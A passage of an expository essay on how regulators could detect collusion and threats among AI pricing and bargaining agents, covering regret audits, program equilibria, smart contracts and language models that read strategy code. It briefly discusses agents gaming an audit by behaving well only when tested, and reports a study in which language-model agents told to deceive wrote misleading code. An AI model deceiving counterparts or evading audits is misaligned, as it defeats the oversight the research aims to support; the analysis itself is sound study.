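In 1962 the Harvard law professor Donald Turner argued that the law could not sensibly forbid sellers from charging the same high price if they had not agreed to do so. In a market with few sellers, each knows that the others will probably match a price cut, and any sensible seller considers this. A court that found such sellers guilty would have to tell them what to do instead. It could order them to ignore their rivals' reactions, which no rational business would do, or it could set the price itself. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) quotes Judge Stephen Breyer making the same complaint in 1988. He thought it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy".

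Richard Posner disagreed with Turner in 1969. He argued that a seller that raises its price hoping others will follow is making them an offer, which they accept by following. Courts could infer this kind of collusion from economic evidence, such as unusually high profits and stable market shares, and deter it with fines and damages, without setting prices themselves. Louis Kaplow extended the argument in a 2013 book. He argued that customers lose the same amount whether or not the sellers talk, and that a law requiring proof of communication misses the markets where collusion is easiest, because sellers there don't need to talk.

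American courts have mostly sided with Turner. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Posner himself, by then a judge, applied that rule in 2015 when he decided in favor of phone companies accused of fixing the price of text messages. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* identifies two arguments for the rule, that tacit collusion is hard to prove because parallel prices may be independent responses to the same market, and that it is hard to remedy, which was Breyer's concern. The article argues that the assumptions behind the rule do not apply to algorithms.

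Current American law reaches shared pricing software more easily than independent agents, because a shared tool can act as a go-between for competitors. PYMNTS's *Between Efficiency and Illegality* recounts the first criminal case on algorithmic pricing, in which David Topkins pleaded guilty in 2015 to coordinating the prices of posters sold online. In 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that landlords used its rent-setting software to share confidential information and align their rents. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) describes San Francisco's 2024 rules on rent-setting software as an outright ban. California's AB 325 took effect in January 2026, but SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* points out that it targets only collusion through shared tools. American law still mostly doesn't cover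 agents that arrive at high prices separately.

### Regret

The audit that Hartline, Long and Zhang propose would cover those agents. It measures regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned by acting differently against the same moves by others. For a seller, take one round and hold the rival's price and the customers' preferences fixed. If the seller would have sold *x*(*p*) units at price *p*, and each unit costs it *c*, its profit would have been

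*u*(*p*) = (*p* − *c*) × *x*(*p*).

External regret compares the seller's actual profit with what it could have earned by charging one price throughout. If *p*ₜ is the price it charged in round *t*, and *u*ₜ gives the profits available in that round, then

external regret = the largest average of *u*ₜ(*p*) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ) over all rounds, for any single price *p*.

Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, allows a more selective change. A swap rule σ replaces each price with another, for example "charge 0.60 whenever you charged 0.66, and leave your other prices alone". Then

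calibrated regret = the largest average of *u*ₜ(σ(*p*ₜ)) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ) over all rounds, for any swap rule σ.

Suppose two sellers have no costs and can set prices in steps of 0.05. Customers buy one unit per round from the cheaper seller, or half a unit from each if the prices match. Both sellers always charge 1, so each earns 0.5 a round. If one had charged 0.95 while the other stayed at 1, it would have sold the whole unit and earned 0.95, so its regret is 0.45 a round. Both formulas give this answer because the seller used only one price.

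If its rival would have responded to a different price with a long price war, the seller's best choice was to charge 1 and give up the 0.45. But the regret calculation leaves out the price war because it assumes that the rival's prices would have stayed the same. A seller deterred by a threat will therefore show regret even if it made no mistake. Another measure, policy regret, accounts for how rivals would have reacted, so the deterred seller might have none. Hartline and colleagues consider policy regret unsuitable because sellers without it can still end up with prices that the researchers regard as collusive.

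Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. A court could do this by limiting the firm's calibrated regret. Sellers can comply with such a limit because researchers have known for years how to build algorithms whose calibrated regret shrinks towards zero whatever the other sellers do.

The audit uses calibrated rather than external regret because a seller with private information can collude and still have no external regret. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, each customer values the two products at random amounts between 0 and 1, and the sellers' costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Competitive prices would be about 0.50 and 0.55, but both sellers charge 0.66, except that seller 1 can recognise customers who value both products at 0.5 or less and charges them 0.30. Seller 1 earns about 0.178 a round, slightly more than the 0.177 it could earn from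 the best single price, so it has no external regret. But it would earn about 0.013 more if it charged 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and calibrated regret counts this missed gain.

In the 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues show that an audit based on external regret can fail even if no seller has private information. One seller can manipulate the other's learning algorithm, if it is of a common type, into charging high prices for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers profit, and neither has external regret in the long run.

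### What the auditor needs

An auditor can observe how much a seller sold at the price it charged, but not how much it would have sold at another price. The 2024 audit therefore requires the seller's algorithm to draw its price at random in each round, with every possible price having some probability. The seller logs the probabilities, the price and the sales. If the algorithm gives 0.95 a probability of 1%, the auditor estimates sales at that price by multiplying the sales by 100 in rounds where 0.95 is drawn and entering zero in all the others. The average of these estimates is accurate, even though the estimates for single rounds are far off.

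The auditor then calculates the seller's regret for every cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest figure. The seller passes if this figure plus a margin of error is at most twice the regret target. The auditor doesn't need the source code or other sellers' data. The audit uses data from real sales, so an agent can't pass by behaving well only when it recognises a test. Hartline and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning about tests run outside normal use.

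The main practical problem is the amount of data. The number of rounds that guarantees an accurate result is

*T* = 2 × ln(2*k*²/α) × (*k* × *p*ₘₐₓ/*r*)² × (1/π + 1)²,

where *k* is the number of possible prices, *p*ₘₐₓ the highest price, *r* the regret target, π the smallest probability given to any price, and α the accepted chance of error. With 20 prices up to 1, a target of 0.05, a minimum probability of 1% and a 5% chance of error, *T* is about 32 billion. With fewer than about 8 billion rounds, the margin of error alone would fail a seller whose rarest price had a 1% chance each time, however honest it was. That seller would also have to choose at least a fifth of its prices at random (20 × 1%). If it reduced the random share to 2%, it would need about 100 times as many rounds.

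These figures are for the worst case, so the regret estimates may become useful much sooner. Still, Hartline and colleagues say their method is better suited to online markets with frequent transactions and a lot of data. Two agents that negotiate one contract a week would never produce enough data.

The 2025 refinement no longer requires a seller to try every price. Instead, the auditor makes the worst-case assumption that an untried price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price the seller did try, or to the whole market if the seller tried no lower price. In the worked example, an auditor who knew the costs would find the full regret of 0.45 even if neither seller had ever charged less than 1. But an honest seller with no costs that always charges 0.50 and sells to 40% of customers would also fail, because the auditor would assume that 0.45 would have sold to everyone. To pass,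 the seller has to experiment with lower prices and show that they don't earn more.

### What a pass proves

If a seller passes, its price in each round was close to the best response to its rivals' behavior, at least for some plausible cost. If the calibrated regret of every seller vanishes at its true cost, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game, in which no seller could gain by changing its price in that round alone. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that threats have no force in a one-round game because nobody can carry them out afterwards. In the markets that Hartline and colleagues study, prices must then be competitive.

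A seller could pass such an audit even if its policy contained a threat. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller that flips a coin to decide whether to run a collusive algorithm or a competitive one. If it ends up running the competitive one, it passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin. They call this standard consequentialist, meaning that it depends only on what happened, and argue that observable data can't support any other. An agent whose policy contained a severe punishment could pass in the same way, as long as nobody had given up profit to avoid it.

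A failure isn't proof of a threat either, since some sellers will fail because their software is bad at setting prices. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good algorithms are easy to obtain and a business that wants profit has no good reason to use a bad one. That may be fair to a large retailer, but a small shop could break the law by buying poor software.

### Regulators who don't know the seller's costs

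In the worked example, suppose the auditor thinks that the sellers might have a cost of *c* per unit. Each would earn 0.5 × (1 − *c*) at the shared price of 1, and 0.95 − *c* by undercutting. The regret is the difference,

0.45 − 0.5*c*.

At the true cost of zero, this figure is 0.45. It drops to 0.20 at a cost of 0.5 and to zero at 0.9, because a seller that makes so little on each unit gains nothing from selling twice as many at a lower price. Since the auditor keeps the lowest figure across the plausible range of costs, a regulator who can't rule out a cost of 0.9 will pass two sellers who have no costs and charge the monopoly price.

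Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with Q-learning agents. The two sellers' true costs were 0.1 and 0.2, and the competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. Over a million rounds, most pairs settled at 0.60 and 0.65. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 a round at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the regulator knew its cost but pass if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible. The seller's algorithm used the true cost throughout and still reached prices that would suit a seller with higher costs.

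American competition law judges conduct in two ways. A per se rule forbids conduct outright, such as price-fixing, while the rule of reason requires a full inquiry into its purpose and effects. Hartline and colleagues present the audit as a per se rule but recommend a rule-of-reason inquiry to establish which costs are realistic. Invoices might be enough to establish the costs of a shop that buys its goods from a wholesaler. An AI agent's costs could be much harder to establish if they depend on how it values its owner's time, data or computing power.

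### High prices from sellers that cannot threaten

The Q-learning agents in this simulation had no memory of past prices, so they could not have punished anyone for undercutting. Their prices were still high, and the audit would fail them if the regulator knew their costs. That result is right from a customer's point of view, but it is a false alarm for an enforcer looking for threats. Researchers have found at least three other ways such false alarms can happen.

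One way is for a seller to commit to a fixed pattern of prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) study two sellers with no costs. Customers will pay up to 1 and buy from the seller with the lower price, so competition should drive the price almost to zero. One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm, whose average regret shrinks towards zero against any opponent. The other draws its price from the same distribution in every round. Nothing the learner does can change that distribution, so the other seller's strategy cannot contain a threat.

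Suppose the fixed seller chooses every price between 0 and 1 with equal probability. If the learner charges *p*, it makes the sale with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p* × (1 − *p*) on average. This is highest at 0.5, so the learner settles there and earns 0.25 a round. It doesn't cut its price further because its rival's random prices are often high. Charging 0.4, for example, would win 60% of the sales but earn only 0.24 a round. The fixed seller makes the sale in the half of the rounds when its price is below 0.5. Its average price in those rounds is 0.25, so it earns 0.125 a round. Customers pay 0.375 on average instead of almost nothing.

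The fixed seller can do better with a different distribution. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated that with the best one, each seller earns about 0.37 a round, so customers pay about 0.74. With 100 possible prices, this distribution makes every price from 0.36 to 0.98 about equally profitable for the learner, and a slight adjustment makes the learner favour 0.98. If the learner's algorithm also has no swap regret, neither seller can gain much by switching to another algorithm.

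In any single round, the fixed seller could earn more by undercutting the learner. If the learner is charging 0.98, the fixed seller could charge 0.97 and earn 0.97 instead of about 0.37, so the audit would measure regret of about 0.6 a round, more than in the worked example. The seller holds back because the learner would soon lower its price too. That reaction is ordinary competition, but the audit can't distinguish it from punishment, because either one gives a seller a reason to forgo a quick gain.

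Sellers can also raise prices because they misunderstand each other. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) models two firms that care only about current profit, so a future price war can't deter them. Each firm uses past data to estimate how its rival's price moves with its own. For illustration, suppose each firm has no costs and sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. The competitive price is 4. A firm that thinks its rival will stay at 4 also charges 4. But a firm that thinks its rival will match any price it sets expects to sell 12 − p units, so it charges 6, the price a cartel would choose.

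In the model, random shocks usually keep the two prices unrelated and close to the competitive level. Occasionally, both firms happen to raise prices together a few times. Each starts to believe that the other is matching its increases and raises its price again, which gives the other more evidence for the same belief. Prices climb quickly to the cartel level. The prices then stop moving together, and they drift back down as the firms undercut each other. A chart of these prices looks like a cartel breaking up in a price war. Cho and Williams conclude that coordinated price rises do not prove collusion without further evidence, such as inside information about the algorithms.

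Finally, sellers may never discover that undercutting is profitable. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that this can happen to Q-learning agents that begin with a value of zero for every price. Suppose both agents charge the high price in their first few experiments. The value they assign to that price rises above zero while the others stay at zero, so they become more likely to choose it again. If neither tries a lower price before the experiments end, both keep charging the high price permanently. The proof shows only that the probability of this is above zero, and it relies on a single unlikely sequence in which neither agent ever tries another price. The same argument shows that agents can get stuck at the competitive price.

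Chica and colleagues also describe agents that learn a real punishment, much like Grudger's in the prisoner's dilemma. The audit gives much the same result for most of these cases, but a forced deviation would help distinguish agents that learned to punish from agents that never learned to undercut.

| Why prices are high | Would undercutting bring deliberate punishment? | Who shows regret at true costs? |
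|---|---|---|
| Each seller would start a price war | Yes | Both |
| A fixed seller faces a learner | No | Mainly the fixed seller |
| Each seller expects the other to match it | No | Both, while prices are high |
| Neither has learned that undercutting pays | No | Both |

These routes to high prices may be uncommon in practice. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) found in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* that most of the learning algorithms they tested ended up at or near competitive prices. High prices lasted only when a few sellers used the same version of certain algorithms, and combining different algorithms quickly brought prices down. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) finds in a theoretical model that a single human seller who switches to a no-regret strategy can also lower prices. But an enforcer who sees a high price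 already knows that something unusual has happened, and needs to know how often threats are the cause, which nobody has measured.

### Is one seller enough?

In *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, Jason Hartline (2026) objects to the word "collusion" in the title of the paper by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues. He argues that collusion depends on the choices of two or more parties. In that paper's setting, only the fixed seller fails to behave competitively, so he would call the outcome non-competitive but not collusive. According to the 2025 audit paper, the fixed seller would fail the audit, so a regulator who audited every seller would still prevent the high prices.

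Abada and colleagues, in a 2024 paper quoted by Bichler and colleagues, argue that high prices themselves harm consumers, whatever policy or learning algorithm produced them. On this view, Hartline's distinction is irrelevant to whether the law should act, because a customer who pays 0.74 for something that should cost almost nothing is harmed just as much when only one seller is responsible.

Harm is a good reason to want lower prices, but an enforcer still has to decide whom to sanction. Fining both sellers would punish the learner for responding sensibly to its rival. The audit handles this better than a price cap because it assesses each seller separately and would pass the learner.

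A pending American case may test whether the law covers one-sided conduct. *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the Federal Trade Commission's claim that Amazon manipulated other shops' pricing algorithms into raising prices. The commission says Amazon built a tool called Project Nessie to predict whether competitors would follow its price increases. The commission brought the claim under a law against unfair competition that does not require an agreement, and in September 2024 a court refused to dismiss it. If the allegations are true, Amazon got the other shops' algorithms to raise prices without any threat.

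### Cooperation also produces regret

Outside pricing, an audit based on regret can pass an agent that makes a threat and fail its victim. In the earlier example, Bob pays Alice $1,000 and she leaves her button alone. Bob's regret is $1,000, because he would be $1,000 richer if he had kept his money and Alice had still left the button alone. Alice, who made the threat, has no regret, because taking the money and leaving the button alone was her best response to being paid.

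The enforcer could treat Bob's regret as a clue about Alice instead of a violation by Bob. But a borrower who repays a debt and a customer who pays after a delivery have the same regret, because keeping the money would be more profitable in that round. They pay to avoid consequences such as a lawsuit or a bad reputation. Regret leaves out all such consequences, whether or not they are legitimate.

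In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an enforcer that punished high regret would punish fair cooperation more than extortion, and would not punish mutual defection. Two players who always cooperate earn 3 points a round each, but either could have earned 5 by defecting against the same moves, so each has a regret of 2. When Alice extorts Bob and he always cooperates, he earns 21/11 and could have earned 39/11 by defecting, so his regret is about 1.64. Alice's is about 1.27. Two players who always defect have no regret.

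Low regret is a good target in pricing because regulators want sellers to "defect" against each other, which benefits customers. Economists can also estimate the competitive price from costs and demand, which provides a benchmark. Most bargains between agents have no such benchmark, so an enforcer who sees only how the money was divided needs some theory of what each side was due. This is the problem of choosing a baseline to separate threats from offers, applied to outcomes.

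Bargaining theory doesn't supply a benchmark that separates threats from honest bargaining. Its best-known formula, due to John Nash, predicts a division from what each party would get if they failed to agree. Suppose that Alice and Bob are dividing $100, value every dollar equally, and get nothing without a deal. The formula gives them $50 each. If Alice has an honest offer of $40 from someone else, it gives her $70 and Bob $30. If she instead has no other offer but has committed to destroying $40 of Bob's property if they don't agree, at no cost to herself, the division is the same. An enforcer can't tell the honest offer from the threat by looking at the division.

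A marketplace could create benchmarks for some routine dealings by publishing standard rates for storage or bandwidth, or by requiring agents to record what each payment is for. Large departures from the rates, or payments with no stated purpose, would then justify a closer look. This would work best for standard goods that many agents trade and least well for one-off deals, where agents have the most to bargain over.

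### Liability without fault

An enforcer could still hold agents' owners responsible for suspicious outcomes without asking how they came about. This would be strict liability, under which a person can be liable for a result without intending it or causing it through carelessness. It is appealing for AI agents because their intentions are hard to establish, and it would give owners a reason to test their agents before releasing them. It would most deter owners who can predict and control what their agents do.

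Pricing comes close to meeting that condition. Hartline and colleagues insist that a seller must be able to comply whatever its competitors do, and a seller can do this by using an algorithm with low calibrated regret. An agent can't similarly ensure that it complies with a rule against accepting money that was paid out of fear. Bob, for example, may pay Alice because he has misunderstood why she owns a button. She could protect herself by returning any payment she can't explain, but she would first have to realise that he was afraid of her.

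Wrongful findings do more harm when the penalty is large. Suppose a threat earns $1,000 and the enforcer detects a quarter of threats. A penalty below $4,000 would leave threats profitable on average. If the enforcer also wrongly flags 2% of honest deals and imposes a $4,000 penalty on each, every honest deal carries an expected cost of $80. Agents would then avoid any deal worth less than $80 to the side that could be penalized. The cost would fall most heavily on agents whose outcomes are unusual for innocent reasons, such as a seller with high costs that it can't document or a negotiator with an excellent alternative offer.

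It would also apply to sellers run by language models that keep prices high to avoid a price war nobody has threatened. That might be acceptable if the purpose is to protect customers, since the owners can switch to a different model or prompt, but it would be hard to defend as a punishment for threats.

An enforcer needs less certainty to impose milder consequences. It could use a suspicious outcome only to decide which agents to investigate, or it could reverse an unexplained payment and let the parties make the deal again with their reasons on record. Honest agents would lose some time, while a threatener would lose its gain and have to repeat the threat under observation. Reversal would deter less than a fine, though, because a threatener that sometimes escapes detection still gains overall.

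Whatever the penalty, outcome-based enforcement would miss threats that leave no unusual result. If Green keeps Brown out of Malibu by threatening to beat him up, no money moves and no price changes. If a firm frightens a competitor out of ever entering a market, the competitor has no sales there to audit. Other threats win things that are hard to price, such as a reviewer's approval or an agent's silence about a fault. A careful threatener could also keep its demands within the normal range, asking for a 5% discount where discounts of up to 10% are common. Once agents know which outcomes attract attention, their owners can train them to get what they want in other ways.

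## Programs and smart contracts that carry the commitment in their text

A threat that leaves no trace in prices or transfers may still appear in an agent's code. If the agent runs an ordinary program, the code specifies how it responds to both refusal and compliance, and an enforcer who obtains the code can read both responses. Trained models are harder to check because their policies are encoded in billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read this way.

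### A program that reads its opponent

The idea of letting programs read each other before they play a game goes back to a 1988 paper by Howard, according to van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, worked it out formally. Each player submits a program, each program receives the text of the other, and each then outputs a move. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players could submit this program:

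```
if the other program's text is identical to mine:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3 points. If one player submits anything else, the other program defects and that player gets at most 1 point. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The players cooperate in a single round, with no reputation at stake and no chance to retaliate later.

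Alice can use the same structure to extort Bob. As before, she has a button that would destroy his $10,000 and cost her $500 to press:

```
if Bob's program is exactly "send Alice $1,000":
    leave the button alone
else:
    press the button
```

Bob keeps $9,000 if he submits the one-line program that Alice wants, and loses everything if he submits anything else. So he pays, Alice's program doesn't press the button, and its last line never runs. Anyone who reads her program can see the threat, but a log of the instructions that ran would show only that the program compared two texts and then did nothing.

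An unused punishment doesn't prove extortion, though, because the cooperative program has one too. Tennenholtz's main theorem relies on such punishments. He shows that a program equilibrium can produce any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least its threat point, meaning the most it could secure if everyone else tried to hold it down. For Bob,

threat point = the minimum, over Alice's strategies, of the best payoff Bob can get against that strategy.

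Bob's threat point is zero, because Alice can ruin him whatever he does. Alice's is $10,000, because the worst Bob can do to her is refuse to pay. If Bob could send any amount, any payment from nothing to his entire $10,000 could therefore be part of an equilibrium. The theorem covers both fair bargains and extortion, and in Tennenholtz's proof the programs for both contain punishments that never run.

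### Declining to commit is no protection

Conditional commitments can take forms other than programs. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) studies conditional commitment devices, which can be anything that selects a player's move in response to the other player's device. Examples include a shop's promise to match any competitor's price, a legal contract and a hired lawyer.

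Conditional commitment devices need careful wording. If two shops both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each device respond to the other device rather than to the move it produces. A newspaper could apply the same rule by accepting only advertisements that specify a price for every advertisement a competitor might place.

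In one divorce example, each spouse can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they settle amicably, and neither would gain by switching to a tough one.

Kalai and colleagues call these commitments voluntary because each spouse can choose not to hire a lawyer. But a flexible lawyer is aggressive towards a spouse who has none, even if that spouse intends to cooperate. Being free to make no commitment doesn't protect a spouse from the other's commitment. An enforcer should therefore be wary of the defence that a target was free to stay out of the arrangement.

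### What an inspector can work out from the text

Alice's program is short enough to understand at a glance, but a real agent might submit thousands of lines. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) cites Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 proof that no general procedure can determine from a program's text whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. One example is pressing the button if Bob refuses.

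A two-line program shows why:

```
run program M
press the button
```

This program presses the button only if another program, M, finishes. If an inspector had a procedure that could always tell whether a program would press the button, they could use it to tell whether any given M ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

Rice's theorem applies to procedures that must handle every possible program, so an enforcer can often avoid it by restricting which programs agents may use. Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so every program in it finishes and an inspector can follow every branch. A limit on running time has a similar effect, since an inspector could in principle run a bounded program on every input it might receive. Running every input may still take too long, because forty independent yes-or-no conditions allow about 1.1 trillion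 combinations. An inspector would then need software that can rule out many combinations at once.

An enforcer could also refuse to run any program that doesn't come with a proof that it will never press the button. The program's author would have to find the proof, and the enforcer would only have to check it, which is usually much easier. The enforcer would also reject some programs that would never press the button but whose authors couldn't prove it.

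Researchers have designed agents that make a similar demand of each other. One is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. It searches for a proof, up to a maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and it cooperates only if it finds one. Earlier researchers proved that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other first. Duclaux and colleagues formalized this theory in Lean, a system that checks mathematical proofs by computer.

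Instead of proving things about its opponent, a program can run it, but two programs that simulate each other might never stop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses programs that avoid this by cooperating with a small probability ε and simulating the opponent otherwise. With two players, the chain of simulations ends after about 1/ε steps on average. With three, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so their number can grow without limit. An inspector who tests such agents by running them would have the same difficulty.

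Alice has an easier task than the inspector because she can dictate Bob's text, while the inspector has to understand whatever she wrote. Landis and Schwartzbach point out that a contract that threatens someone into using contract X only has to check whether the target has used exactly X, not work out what other contracts would do. A marketplace could remove Alice's advantage by accepting only programs from a list of approved templates, though this would exclude unusual but honest deals.

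### When the text is clear and the case is not

Suppose an inspector understands a program perfectly and finds this clause:

```
if Bob has not sent Alice $1,000 by Friday:
    destroy Bob's deposit of $10,000
```

If Alice gained control of Bob's money without his consent, the clause is extortion. If Bob borrowed $1,000 from her and put up the deposit as security, it is an ordinary, though harsh, loan term. If Bob took $1,000 from her last week, she may be using the clause to get it back, and an enforcer might accept that as a defence.

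The code is the same in all three cases, but they differ in whether Bob owes the money and how the program came to control his deposit. An enforcer would need records of the parties' earlier dealings to establish the baseline. Even a record of Bob's consent might not be enough, since he could have consented under an earlier threat.

### Language models as authors and readers of programs

Programs written by people have had little success at analysing each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' code, the top three ignored it and played randomly. Language models are better at reading code, so they could make program games practical.

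Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies from the Axelrod library and had them predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. They also removed comments and disguised the names of the strategies, and in the hardest version they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

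| Share of correct predictions | Original code | Comments and strategy names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), reasoning step by step | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The stronger models lost little accuracy when the names were removed, so they were mostly following the logic of the code. This is useful to an enforcer because an agent can give a punishing function a friendly name. An inspector could remove names and comments as a precaution. The models were less accurate on programs that make random choices. Newer models would probably do better overall.

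However, Grudger and Cooperator behave identically in this test, so a model could get a perfect score without noticing that Grudger punishes defection, which is what an enforcer most needs to know. A better test for an enforcer would require the model to identify what each program does after its partner defects. Researchers could find the right answers by running the same programs against a partner that defects.

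Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They used the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other. In each of ten stages, both agents wrote a new program after seeing the other's previous one, and the programs then played ten rounds. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. They repeated each pairing ten times.

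GPT-4o judged the programs. The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones that often wrote code designed mainly to mislead, but they didn't score much better than their opponents. Programs became simpler over time in the prisoner's dilemma, as agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, but they mostly became more complicated in the Coin Game. This suggests that programs would be harder to inspect in realistic settings.

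The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of the later programs to be independent of the opponent's previous one, so the agents were still reacting to each other, but much of the reacting had moved from the programs to the models that rewrote them. A program reveals an agent's whole commitment only if the agent can't replace it, so an inspector who read one of these programs would learn how it would respond during the next ten rounds, but not how the model would rewrite it if the opponent refused to cooperate.

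### Policies written in English

If a language model is going to interpret a program anyway, players could submit descriptions of their strategies instead. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) takes a step in this direction by using language models as approximate interpreters of code. Glass replaces the code with a short English document describing each player's strategy. In his game, one player decides whether to split a sum equally with another or take it all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both documents and decides what the first player's strategy requires.

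Glass entered nine strategies. The most successful was Mirror, which shares with exactly those players who would share with it. The strategy that always takes came last, and the one that always shares came second to last. Sharing lost a player little under this scoring, since receiving one share made up for giving about five, but Glass reports that conditional sharing did well across a wide range of payoffs.

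Two of the strategies show that a fully public rule can still be disputed. Cooperation Coalition takes from anyone who shares with exploiters, including players who share with everybody. Chivalry treats each player the way that player would treat someone who always shares. When the two met, each took from the other. Cooperation Coalition punishes players for supporting exploiters, and Chivalry punishes Cooperation Coalition for taking from players who always share. Either author could call their own rule a defence and the other a threat, and an enforcer couldn't settle the argument by reading the rules more closely.

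A description may also fail to determine what an agent will do. When two Mirrors meet, their descriptions are equally consistent with both sharing or both taking. Claude chose to share, but another model might choose differently, so an inspector who reads a policy written in English would also need to know which model will interpret it.

### Contracts that let one side commit first

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by many computers. They can hold money and pay it out automatically, and their creators can't stop them once they are running. This keeps agents from replacing their programs and gives Alice the binding commitment she needs.

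*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) represents a game as a tree in which every branch is a possible move. A player who deploys a contract cuts off some of their own branches before play starts. If Alice cuts off the branch where she does nothing after Bob refuses, she can only respond to a refusal by pressing the button. A second contract can complicate the game, because the first can specify different cuts for each contract the other player might deploy.

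Their method for solving games with two contracts works backwards from the end of the tree and lists the outcomes that the first player to commit could bring about. At its centre is a function that they call "threaten". When Alice commits first,

threaten(*A*, *B*) = the outcomes in *A* that Bob prefers to at least one outcome in *B*.

In the button example, suppose Bob first chooses whether to pay, and Alice can press the button only if he refuses. Alice can bring about payment, because Bob prefers $9,000 to nothing. She can also bring about a refusal with no punishment, because he prefers $10,000 to $9,000. She can't bring about the punishment, because he would pay to avoid it. Of the two outcomes she can bring about, she prefers payment. The method thus identifies the threat even though the punishment isn't among the outcomes it lists.

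The result changes if Bob commits first. He can deploy a contract that never pays, no matter what contract Alice deploys. Pressing the button would then cost her $500 and gain her nothing, so she doesn't press it. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach note that deploying a contract first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty one. An enforcer would therefore want reliable records of when each side committed, although the earlier contract could be either the threat or the defence against it.

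### Checking whether a market is safe

An enforcer might prefer to check in advance whether a market allows such threats. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if letting players commit, in any order, would not change its equilibrium payoffs. The term is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm commits before the other.

For two players who can see every earlier move, a computer can check this quickly. The time grows roughly with the number of points in the tree multiplied by the number of possible endings, so a game with 1,000 points and 500 endings needs about 500,000 steps. With three or more players and hidden information, the problem is NP-hard even if only one player can commit, so no known method is fast in every case. With no limit on the number of players, it is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still.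 These results concern the worst cases, and a marketplace could keep its games simple enough to check.

Landis and Schwartzbach also prove that if a game is safe when several players can commit, it remains safe when fewer can. An enforcer who doesn't know which agents can commit could therefore test the market as if they all could.

They apply their test to two escrow contracts, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. In the first, the seller publishes a digital fingerprint of the item, and both sides pay a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract compares the item with the fingerprint. A buyer who disputes a genuine delivery loses both the price and the deposit.

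Suppose the item is worth $100 to the buyer, the price is $60 and the deposit is $20. An honest sale gains the buyer $40. But the seller could first commit to sending the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the delivery. If the buyer refuses, there is no sale and the buyer gains nothing. If the buyer agrees, the genuine item arrives, and the buyer disputes it, loses $80 and keeps something worth $100. The buyer gives in because that is still a gain of $20.

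The seller earns no more from this attack than from an honest sale. Landis and Schwartzbach assume that an otherwise indifferent seller would rather hurt the buyer, so the attack requires some malice. In the escrow record, the seller would appear honest and the buyer would appear to have lied about a delivery, so an enforcer who relied on that record would blame the victim. The enforcer could see what had happened by reading the seller's other contract.

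The second escrow contract sends disputes to an arbiter who sometimes makes mistakes. The seller could lose the sale in a false dispute, so the seller no longer wants to provoke one. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that this contract is resilient. Where a market's rules can remove the gain from a threat in this way, the enforcer has less need to detect the threat.

### Who gets to see the commitment

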